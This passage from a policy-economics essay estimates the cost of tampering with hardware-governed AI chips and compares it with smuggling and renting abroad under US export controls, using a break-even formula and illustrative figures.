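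People probably cost more than equipment. If 50 engineers work for two years at $200,000 a year each, they cost $20 million. Equipment at $2 million and 200 ruined chips at $48,000 each bring the total to about $32 million. The staffing numbers are invented, and a harder target would need far more people. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state openly breaking a treaty and putting thousands of experts on the problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design meant to resist a secret $1 billion project. So $30 million to $1 billion seems a reasonable range for F, though an attacker who finds a flaw by luck could spend much less.

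A bounty would give better evidence of the cost. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommended a public prize for finding security weaknesses in existing AI chips. If a large prize went unclaimed for years, that would at least suggest that finding such weaknesses was expensive.

The only figure for the cost per chip comes from the LessWrong user jonathan h, who is with TamperSec, a developer of anti-tamper enclosures for AI hardware. He estimates that altering the logic on a single chip probably costs less than $1,000. His supporting example involved reading the memory of a simple hobbyist processor, which is quite different from changing the circuits of an H100. TamperSec also benefits commercially if tampering looks cheap. The estimate could still be roughly right for a chip with one weak spot.

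#### Chips that die on the bench

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, warns that opening up a modern accelerator carries "a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon". It does not give a percentage, though that may be the most important number for estimating the cost of breaking a governed chip.

If tampering ruins one $48,000 chip in ten, it adds about $5,300 to the cost of each working chip. Ruining half adds $48,000. An unreliable attack can therefore be very expensive even if it takes only $1,000 in labour. Attackers would get better with practice, though, and the chips they ruin while learning should be counted as a development cost.

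#### Support and updates

Large clusters need frequent repair. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. If hardware caused 78 per cent of all 466 and destroyed a different chip each time, the owner would lose about 15 per cent of its chips a year, worth roughly $7,300 for every chip in the cluster. That estimate is surely much too high, since many faults need only a restart or a new part elsewhere in the server, but it gives an upper limit for what losing free replacements might cost.

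The cost of losing warranty and support depends on the owner. A company that tampers with its licensed chips gives up their warranty. Someone who breaks the lock on a smuggled chip has little support left to lose, because Nvidia already refuses to service smuggled chips.

The cost of losing updates is harder to estimate. A new firmware version may fix the flaw that the attacker used, so the owner has to stay on the old version or break the chip again. Many devices have rollback protection, which refuses any firmware older than a recorded version, so an owner who installs the wrong update may not be able to go back. If the owner installs no updates, newer AI software may no longer run well after a year or two.

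### Reusable breaks

A reusable break is an attack that, once developed, works on every chip of the same design. A flaw in the firmware that checks licences is the obvious example. Finding it may take years, but applying it to the ten-thousandth chip costs almost nothing. The development cost per chip then falls in proportion to the number of chips:

| Chips unlocked | Share of a $30 million development cost | Share of a $1 billion development cost |
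|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300,000 | $10 million |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $300 | $10,000 |

A buyer of 100 chips would never pay for even the cheaper attack, but for a buyer of 100,000 chips it costs less than 1 per cent of the price of the hardware.

The number of chips an attacker must compromise also depends on the attacker's purpose. Petrie and Aarne point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal data, whereas getting around licences may mean modifying thousands or millions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly predicts that anyone evading rules on AI development would have to compromise a large number of chips. This helps the defender if each chip must be broken separately, but it helps the attacker if the same break can be reused, because the cost of developing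 it is spread over more chips.

The company that uses the chips doesn't have to develop the attack itself. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, any of whom could unlock chips before selling them, as phone shops do with phones. N would then be the number of chips in the whole grey market. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000. Even a $1 billion project would cost only about $3,600 a chip when spread over that many.

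A new chip generation may require a new attack, and the maker can repair a flaw once it learns of it. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop the chip from running without current firmware, so owners could not skip the repair. But a module that no longer works will not enforce this rule, so the repair mainly protects chips that nobody has broken yet.

The development cost can also fall sharply if an insider helps. Petrie and Aarne worry that a single rogue employee could leak firmware that unlocks every device.

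### Making the attacker start again on each chip

The simplest defence is to give each chip its own secret key. An attacker who extracts one key can then unlock only the chip it came from, and has to repeat the extraction for every other chip. If all chips shared a key, an attacker could ruin a hundred of them to extract it and then use a copy to unlock the rest.

Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the keys that current location checks depend on. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

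Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip. The chip holds only a public key, which can check a licence but cannot create one, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it out. The key that creates licences stays with whoever issues them. Anyone who stole it could write unlimited licences, a break they could reuse at practically no cost per chip. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all.

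None of this protects against a design flaw. Even if every chip has a different key, they can all share a bug that lets an attacker skip the licence check without a key.

#### Thousands of locks on one chip

To resist physical attack, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would check licences independently and control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. When its allowance runs out, a block stops performing that operation and the chip's calculations go wrong. At under 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

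The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Take TamperSec's sort of figure and assume that, with the preparation shared, each further change costs only $100. Disabling 5,000 blocks then costs $500,000 a chip. Reliability is an even bigger problem. If each change succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all 5,000 do is

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent,

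so more than 99 chips in 100 would fail. A contributor to *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, an online discussion, has a similar hope that bypassing a lock could become about as difficult as manufacturing the chip.

Ansari is less convinced. He thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need, and he notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no hardened shell around them. The extra area would not be a great obstacle, since even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip. A flaw common to all the blocks would be much worse, so Petrie would mix several designs with different cryptography, including some that use none.

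#### Packaging that fights back

Tamper-responsive packaging surrounds the chip with sensors and disables it if somebody breaks in. The packaging can do this simply by deleting the key the chip needs to start, which O'Gara and colleagues say some commercial security modules already do. Petrie and Aarne also describe overloading the circuits with a stored electrical charge or making permanent changes inside the chip. An attacker has to defeat the packaging on every chip, and each failed attempt leaves a chip unusable.

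Detecting tampering is probably harder than destroying the chip in response. The sensors have to detect a careful intruder, keep working when the owner cuts the power, and not be triggered by ordinary heat and vibration. If false alarms destroyed 0.1 per cent of chips a year, the cluster that Aolani plans for ByteDance would lose about $2.5 million of hardware annually. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also make tampering easier to miss.

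One alternative derives a key from the physical properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, without needing a battery. This protects data well but is less effective as a lock on the chip, because the key typically protects firmware, and an attacker who obtains one readable copy of the firmware elsewhere can load it onto every chip.

Strong enclosures exist. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM product. These are specialised security devices, whereas an enclosure for a B200 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Designers could put a whole rack in one enclosure to make cooling and maintenance easier, but an attacker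 would then get 72 chips with one break-in.

*International Security Applications* observes that physical defences are harder to prove sound than software. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden their chips sufficiently.

The table below applies the formula to these cases, with a $30 million development cost, 10,000 working chips at the end, and $48,000 for each chip the attacker obtains. It leaves out lost support.

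| Attack | Added cost per working chip |
|---|---|
| Reusable software flaw, no chips lost | $3,000 |
| One $1,000 physical change per chip, 10 per cent destroyed | About $9,400 |
| One $1,000 physical change per chip, half destroyed | $53,000 |
| 5,000 changes per chip at $100 each | More than $500,000 |

These estimates are illustrative, and better evidence could change any of them by a factor of ten. An attacker would choose the cheapest method available. Petrie's blocks make the last method in the table very expensive, but a governed chip's security also depends on its licence logic, its issuer's key and the employees who handle both.

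### Who is attacking?

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" should not be a yes-or-no property, and sorts attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, or disguise their workloads.
- Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also attack hardware physically, though selectively rather than on an industrial scale.
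- Nation-states have specialised laboratories that can alter or fully reverse-engineer a chip.

Ansari claims that for the lower two tiers, circumvention only has to cost more than compliance, while for nation-states it is enough that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that cheating should cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances.

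This makes the engineering problem look much more manageable. For a company that wants to avoid reporting a training run, compliance means some paperwork and perhaps an audit, so even a tampering cost of $3,000 a chip, or $30 million for 10,000 chips, would probably deter it.

It works less well for a restricted company with smuggled chips. The issuer will not renew the chips' licences, so complying means doing without them. Breaking the lock then has to cost more than the company's next-best way of getting computing power, which is much more than the cost of paperwork.

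A restricted company is also hard to place in the tiers. ByteDance has commercial motives but far more money than most non-state groups, and a Chinese company might get help from state laboratories. Evidence of tampering matters little if the chips are in a Chinese data centre that American inspectors cannot visit.

Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. I expect this is true of Petrie's design, but I doubt it for a chip with a single weak spot. If each chip kept one machine busy for a day, 28 machines could process 10,000 chips in a year, and at $1,000 per chip the work would cost $10 million. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. A back door added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of the production run, so the attacker would not need to open any. Petrie's remedy is to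 take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the design.

### The $1,000 attack on server security

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could defeat the security hardware in current servers with under $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had assumed the equipment would cost about $170,000.

The makers had already said that those products do not protect against physical attacks of this type. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice issued that October, and Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view. The products are meant for data centres whose operators guard the machines. The designers of a purpose-built governed chip would have to assume a hostile owner from the start, so $1,000 is not an estimate of the cost of breaking one.

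The figure is more relevant to mechanisms that reuse existing security features. A RAND report that Ansari cites makes the same point about the H100, whose features protect cloud customers from one another but not the chip from physical attack. Governments that want a mechanism soon would probably have to start with such features, and Petrie and Aarne had already judged that software relying on them was probably insecure against a sophisticated owner. The result is also a reason to be cautious about cost estimates in general, since the earlier one was too high by a factor of at least 170.

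### Getting the chips first

An attacker without chips has to obtain some first. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

The individual cases behind that range vary more. A broker known as Mike handled 4,800 chips that were worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price and resold for $230 million. The price per chip rose from $37,500 to about $48,000, or 1.3 times as much. In another alleged case, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million resold for $103 million, slightly more than double.

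At 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a smuggled $37,500 chip costs an extra $18,750 to $37,500. In the example above, a reusable break spread over 10,000 chips adds $3,000 per chip. For a company that starts with no chips, the smuggler's mark-up could be several times the cost of breaking the lock. But if the attack destroys half the chips, breaking the lock costs more than the mark-up, because the company must buy two chips at the smuggler's price for each one that works.

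The mark-ups are for chips without these locks. Buyers who expected to spend thousands of dollars unlocking each chip would presumably offer less for it, so smugglers would bear part of the cost.

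## When is renting abroad cheaper than tampering?

Until November 2026, a company that would have had to smuggle governed chips could usually rent abroad for less, even if it got a working attack for free. Tampering made more sense for a company that already held locked chips it could neither use nor sell. In the example below, a company with 10,000 such chips could spend up to $589 million developing an attack and still pay less than it would in rent. The remote-access rule makes such attacks more valuable because it makes rented chips harder to get.

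### The break-even formula

Take a company that wants the use of Q chips for a fixed term. The comparison needs six more quantities:

- R, the rent per chip over the whole term;
- a, the net cost of acquiring a chip, which is its price less what it will fetch at the end;
- v, the cost of tampering with one chip;
- y, the share of chips that survive the tampering;
- h, the cost of housing, powering and maintaining a working chip over the term;
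- F, the one-time cost of developing the attack.

Renting costs Q × R. To end up with Q working chips of its own, the company has to obtain and attack Q ÷ y of them, which costs Q × (a + v) ÷ y. It also pays Q × h for hosting and F for the attack. Tampering is therefore cheaper only if

F < Q × [R − (a + v) ÷ y − h].

The right-hand side is the most the attack is worth to this company. It can't exceed the total rent, however cheap the chips and the tampering are. If the company could rent everything it needs for $800 million, a $1 billion attack would cost it more than renting, even if the chips were free. If the right-hand side is negative, renting is cheaper whatever the attack costs to develop.

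The expected loss per chip from renting, such as a forfeited deposit, counts as extra rent, while the expected loss per chip from tampering, such as a seized shipment, counts as an extra cost of owning.

### Three companies that each want 10,000 chips

Suppose the chips are B200s or similar and the term is three years. The rent is $80,000 a chip, which is what Tencent agreed to pay in Japan. Tampering costs $1,000 a chip, the top of TamperSec's rough estimate, and destroys 5 per cent of the chips, which is an invented figure.

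The allowance of $20,000 a chip for hosting is generous. A data hall at the price Speedmatrix agreed with YTL costs about $6,000 per chip, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $4,000, which leaves $10,000 for staff, networking and repairs.

The chips cost $69,000 each, which is the value per chip of the hardware that Aolani plans for ByteDance. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports nearly the same factory price, about $550,000 for an eight-chip B300 server, or $68,750 a chip. The resale value of $19,000 after three years is another assumption.

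| | Bought at the ordinary price | Smuggled at 1.5 times the price | Already held and unsaleable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net acquisition cost, a | $50,000 | $84,500 | $0 |
| Acquisition and tampering, per surviving chip | $53,684 | $90,000 | $1,053 |
| The same plus hosting | $73,684 | $110,000 | $21,053 |
| Rent minus that cost | $6,316 | −$30,000 | $58,947 |
| Most the attack is worth, for 10,000 chips | $63 million | Less than nothing (−$300 million) | $589 million |

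A buyer who pays the ordinary price for Blackwells is probably a front company that has persuaded a server maker to sell to it, because a restricted company cannot lawfully buy them for use in China. This buyer could spend up to $63 million on tampering before renting became cheaper, which would cover only the cheapest attacks in the range of $30 million to $1 billion suggested earlier.

The $63 million ceiling is generous because the formula credits the ruined chips with a resale value. Without that value, the ceiling falls to $53 million. The formula also leaves out interest. An owner pays for its chips at the start, whereas a tenant typically pays a quarter up front and the rest in instalments. At 8 per cent a year, the owner would pay about $6,300 more interest per chip than the tenant. That is nearly the whole margin, so the two routes cost this buyer about the same. Cheaper hosting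 would raise the ceiling by $10 million for every $1,000 saved per chip.

If the chips are smuggled, renting is $300 million cheaper than tampering even if F is zero. Most of that gap comes from the smuggler's mark-up. A smuggled chip with no lock would cost $104,500 over the three years, $24,500 more than renting, and the lock adds only $5,500.

The mark-up of 1.5 times, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, was about right in spring 2026 but is far too low now. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million a server ($425,000 a chip), five to six times the American price. If the buyer could recover half of that on resale, owning would cost about $245,000 a chip, against $132,000 for three years' rent at the median reserved price of a B300. Renting 10,000 chips would then be $1.1 billion cheaper than owning them.

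A company that already holds the chips pays only for the tampering and the hosting, so it could spend almost three-quarters of the rent it avoids on the attack. The $589 million applies to the unusual case of chips that are useless with the lock on, such as smuggled chips whose licences the issuer has refused to renew. A Chinese company whose licensed chips must stay in Malaysia can log in to them from Hangzhou. It doesn't need to rent replacements, so breaking the location lock would save it very little.

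The figure also assumes that the attack is ready on the first day. If the attack takes two years to develop and the chips are worth running for only three, the company saves one year's rent instead of three. This lowers the ceiling to $189 million and removes about two-thirds of the reward for tampering.

Being able to sell the chips has a similar effect. If a buyer would pay $30,000 for each locked chip, perhaps because they could get its licence renewed, the owner would give up that money by using the chip instead, and the ceiling would fall to $274 million.

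### If renting was cheaper, why did companies buy smuggled chips?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, when renting abroad was legal. Either the buyers overpaid or the example omits a relevant factor.

High rents can't explain it, because a B200 still rented for only $2.31 an hour in March 2026. That is about $61,000 over three years, which made renting an even better deal than in the example.

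The resale value is a more promising explanation. Buying smuggled chips at $103,500 would cost the same as renting if they resold for $47,500 after three years, or 46 per cent of the purchase price. In China, old Nvidia chips have sometimes even gained value. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the price of five-year-old servers with A100s, the generation before the H100, tripled to as much as $82,000.

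An owner can also keep the chips running for longer. If the example covers five years, with rent and hosting rising in proportion and no resale value at the end, renting 10,000 chips is only $100 million cheaper than smuggling them.

The remaining gap may be what buyers would pay for control. Some had data that could not leave China, and others may not have found a provider willing to take them. If they paid $10,000 to $30,000 a chip for these reasons, the formula underestimates the value of an attack by $100 million to $300 million for every 10,000 chips. That error is serious for a buyer at the ordinary price, whose ceiling was only $63 million.

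### What if rents rise or the tenant loses access?

With everything else fixed, each extra $10,000 of rent per chip raises the ceiling for 10,000 chips by $100 million. The table gives the ceiling, in millions of dollars, at prices from different parts of the rental market. A negative number means renting is cheaper by that amount even if the attack costs nothing to develop.

| Rent over three years | Per hour | Ordinary price | Smuggled at 1.5 times | Already held |
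|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $2.28 | −137 | −500 | 389 |
| $80,000 (Tencent) | $3.04 | 63 | −300 | 589 |
| $110,000 | $4.19 | 363 | 0 | 889 |
| $132,000 (B300, reserved) | $5.02 | 583 | 220 | 1,109 |
| $210,000 (B200, on-demand) | $7.99 | 1,363 | 1,000 | 1,889 |

Renting 10,000 chips by the hour for three years would make little sense, so the last row is an extreme case. The row for reserved B300s is more realistic for a contract signed in autumn 2026. In that row, smuggled chips could have competed with renting if they still cost only 1.5 times the ordinary price.

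#### Losing the rented chips

Suppose access ends after one year, the provider keeps the 25 per cent deposit, and the company rents replacements at the on-demand price for the other two years. It pays $40,000 for the first year and $140,000 for the other two. The total of $180,000 is $100,000 more than it planned to pay, so each 10 percentage points of risk of losing access adds $10,000 to the expected rent. At a risk of 30 per cent, renting is expected to cost as much as smuggling chips at 1.5 times the price.

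Existing tenants above the threshold can lose access in February 2027 if their provider has no licence, so a risk of 30 per cent no longer looks pessimistic, though it would have in 2025.

Banks have also become a source of risk. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, including $480 million for Aolani, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The loans are for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and other clients. In the largest, for Bridge Data Centres, Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let lenders declare a default. If a provider breached such a clause, a tenant could lose its servers even if BIS never acted.

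Bloomberg found no cancelled deals. But if lenders charged 3 percentage points more interest and a provider borrowed the full $69,000 for each chip, the extra interest would be about $6,200 per chip over three years. If the provider passed that on, the ceiling for a buyer paying the ordinary price would double.

#### Losing the smuggled chips, or failing to break them

If customs officers seize a tenth of the smuggled chips after the buyer has paid, the cost per working chip rises by about $10,000, and renting saves $400 million instead of $300 million. The buyer's expected losses rise further if a firmware update can undo the attack.

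The tampering project may also fail before it unlocks any chips. A company that gives its engineers a 50% chance of success should spend at most half the ceiling, because if they fail it will still have to pay the rent. Half the ceiling is about $295 million if the company already has the chips and about $32 million if it buys them at the ordinary price. The smaller amount would barely cover the cheapest attack costed earlier.

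### What the remote-access rule does to the value of a break

The formula treats R as a price the company can actually pay. Since 19 November 2026, renting 10,000 B200s at one foreign site has required a US licence. Without one, the company could use at most 333 at each site, so it would need

10,000 ÷ 333 = 30.03,

or 31 sites.

The sites must also be unlinked, so the company would have 31 small clusters that it could not easily combine for one big training run. It might also struggle to stay anonymous while arranging 31 contracts because, as Faisal notes, the rule presumes a supplier knows about a prohibited use if a foreign data centre won't or can't disclose its ownership.

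If the company can't rent on the old terms, the ceiling depends on the next available route. For the owner of 10,000 stranded chips, the options look roughly like this:

| Next-best route | Cost per chip over three years | Most the attack is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rent under a licence, or inside the United States, at Tencent's price | $80,000 | $589 million |
| Rent at 31 small sites for about $6.20 an hour | $163,000 | $1.4 billion |
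| Buy smuggled B300s without locks at $425,000 and recover half | $232,500 | $2.1 billion |

The top row shows that the ceiling may stay the same. BIS may grant some licences, and renting in Virginia still appears to be legal. But Nvidia's sellers have reportedly refused to supply neoclouds that serve Chinese companies, and a Chinese company may not want to train its best model within reach of American surveillance. A company that has to use either of the other routes could afford even a $1 billion attack.

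So the rule and the locks depend on each other. While renting was easy, a lock that cost $600 million to defeat was enough to deter this owner, and a stronger one would have added nothing. If renting becomes impossible, defeating the same lock is worth more than three times what it costs.

#### Have buyers already moved to the next route?

The rule left many chips in Asia with no one to rent them. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller gave the rule as its reason for selling.

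The fall in Asian rents helps other customers but not the ones the rule targets. The control applies to whoever holds a chip, so anyone who buys the spare chips takes on the same restrictions. Smugglers will ignore those restrictions, and the thousands of unwanted B300s in Southeast Asia are an obvious source of supply for them.

The grey-market price in China is weaker evidence that tenants have turned to smugglers. In April 2026 traders in Shenzhen quoted 5.5 million to 7 million yuan for a B300 server, according to 财经杂志. That was about 1.5 to 1.9 times the American factory price, in line with Epoch AI's range. By 10 October, before BIS announced the rule, the quotes had passed 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million. The rule can therefore explain at most the last third of the rise to $3.4 million.

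Many of those quotes may never lead to a sale. The article follows a trader who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people waiting outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. He came closest to a deal with a seller who had one server in stock but would sell it only if the buyer also committed to eight more for later delivery. The prices probably reflect a shortage of chips, but they are a poor guide to what 10,000 chips would cost.

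Smuggling seems to have increased when the United States halted exports of the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled between April and July, and Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand appeared to fall after Washington lifted the restriction. In June 2026, a crackdown on smuggling itself, together with a customs freeze, pushed buyers towards old A100s.

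Grunewald has warned that limits on cloud access may increase smuggling for the same reason. If smugglers had to replace even a tenth of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were renting in spring 2026, they would have to move about a fifth more computing power than they did in 2025. Recent arrests may keep them from supplying that much, in which case the extra demand would mainly raise their prices. Either more smuggling or higher prices would make an attack on locked chips more valuable.

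### Is cost the right benchmark?

#### Governments that care more about secrecy

A state laboratory that works on weapons or cryptography may refuse to put its data on a Malaysian server however low the rent, in which case the price of renting doesn't limit what it will spend on tampering. It may also already employ people who can attack chips, so tampering would add little to its budget.

The formula can at least give the cost of this preference. A buyer who smuggles chips at 1.5 times the ordinary price, when it could have rented for $80,000, pays an extra $30,000 per chip for secrecy and control, or $300 million for 10,000 chips. A government can afford that for an important project, but it would be less likely to pay it for every chip that Chinese companies use.

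State-linked buyers don't always insist on secrecy. Tan counted at least eleven that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services abroad. A cluster at home can also be detected. Ansari describes how infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, and how analysts can turn estimates of energy use into rough figures for computing power. Ten thousand B200s would draw about 15 megawatts. Outsiders might find the building, but they couldn't tell from its power use alone whether it was training AI or running a climate simulation.

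The objection holds for military and intelligence work. Cost alone won't stop a state, so a governed chip meant to keep computing power from one has to be judged by how long it resists tampering and how many chips the state could unlock. For a company like Tencent, which was willing to rent 15,000 chips in Japan, cost is still a sensible starting point for judging the chip.

#### One attack, many buyers

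The examples assume that one company with 10,000 chips pays the whole development cost, but a reusable attack could spread that cost across the whole market. Many buyers are small. One vendor told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An attack is worth less than $15 million to an owner of 250 stranded chips, so that owner would never develop one alone.

Its vendor might, since Epoch AI assumes that a typical vendor handles somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

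Sharing the cost of an attack among buyers reduces only F, its fixed cost. For chips smuggled at 1.5 times the ordinary price, renting at $80,000 is cheaper than tampering even when F is zero, so adding buyers would not change the result. Sharing matters a great deal when tampering saves money on each chip before F is counted. At the ordinary price, that saving is $6,316 per chip, so a $1 billion attack pays for itself after about 158,000 chips. For stranded chips, it does so after only 17,000.

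Today's grey-market prices would strengthen the case for sharing an attack. A vendor who paid $69,000 for each locked B300 and sold it unlocked for $425,000 could recover $1 billion from fewer than 3,000 chips, before paying couriers and middlemen. The price would fall as the vendor sold more, and some of the quotes are fictional, but even at a third of that price the vendor would need to sell only about 15,000 chips. Where buyers can no longer rent, a regulator should assume that somebody will find it worthwhile to develop a reusable attack and sell it to everyone else.

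#### Companies that use several routes at once

Large companies use several sources of chips at once, not just the cheapest. Alibaba rents abroad through Apex, is approved to buy H200s and designs its own chips. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned on 19 November that the new rules could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad. Two months earlier, its chief executive had called the company's Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China.

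Alibaba also spent $7.6 billion on capital investment in the quarter to September, up 60 per cent on a year earlier. In the smuggling example, renting saves $300 million, which is 4 per cent of that. A company of this size might pay that much extra for a second source of chips, in case it loses the first.

A company that needs several routes to get enough chips should compare tampering with the most expensive of them. Suppose it needs 30,000 chips, can rent only 20,000 at $80,000 each, and would have to pay $132,000 each for the other 10,000. If it could buy locked chips at the ordinary price, tampering would be worth up to $583 million when compared with the $132,000 price, more than nine times its value when compared with the $80,000 rent.

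This was probably true to some extent even before the rule, because long contracts had tied up much of Southeast Asia's capacity. The rent a company would pay for the next 10,000 chips therefore limits the value of an attack, and that can be much more than it pays for those it already rents.
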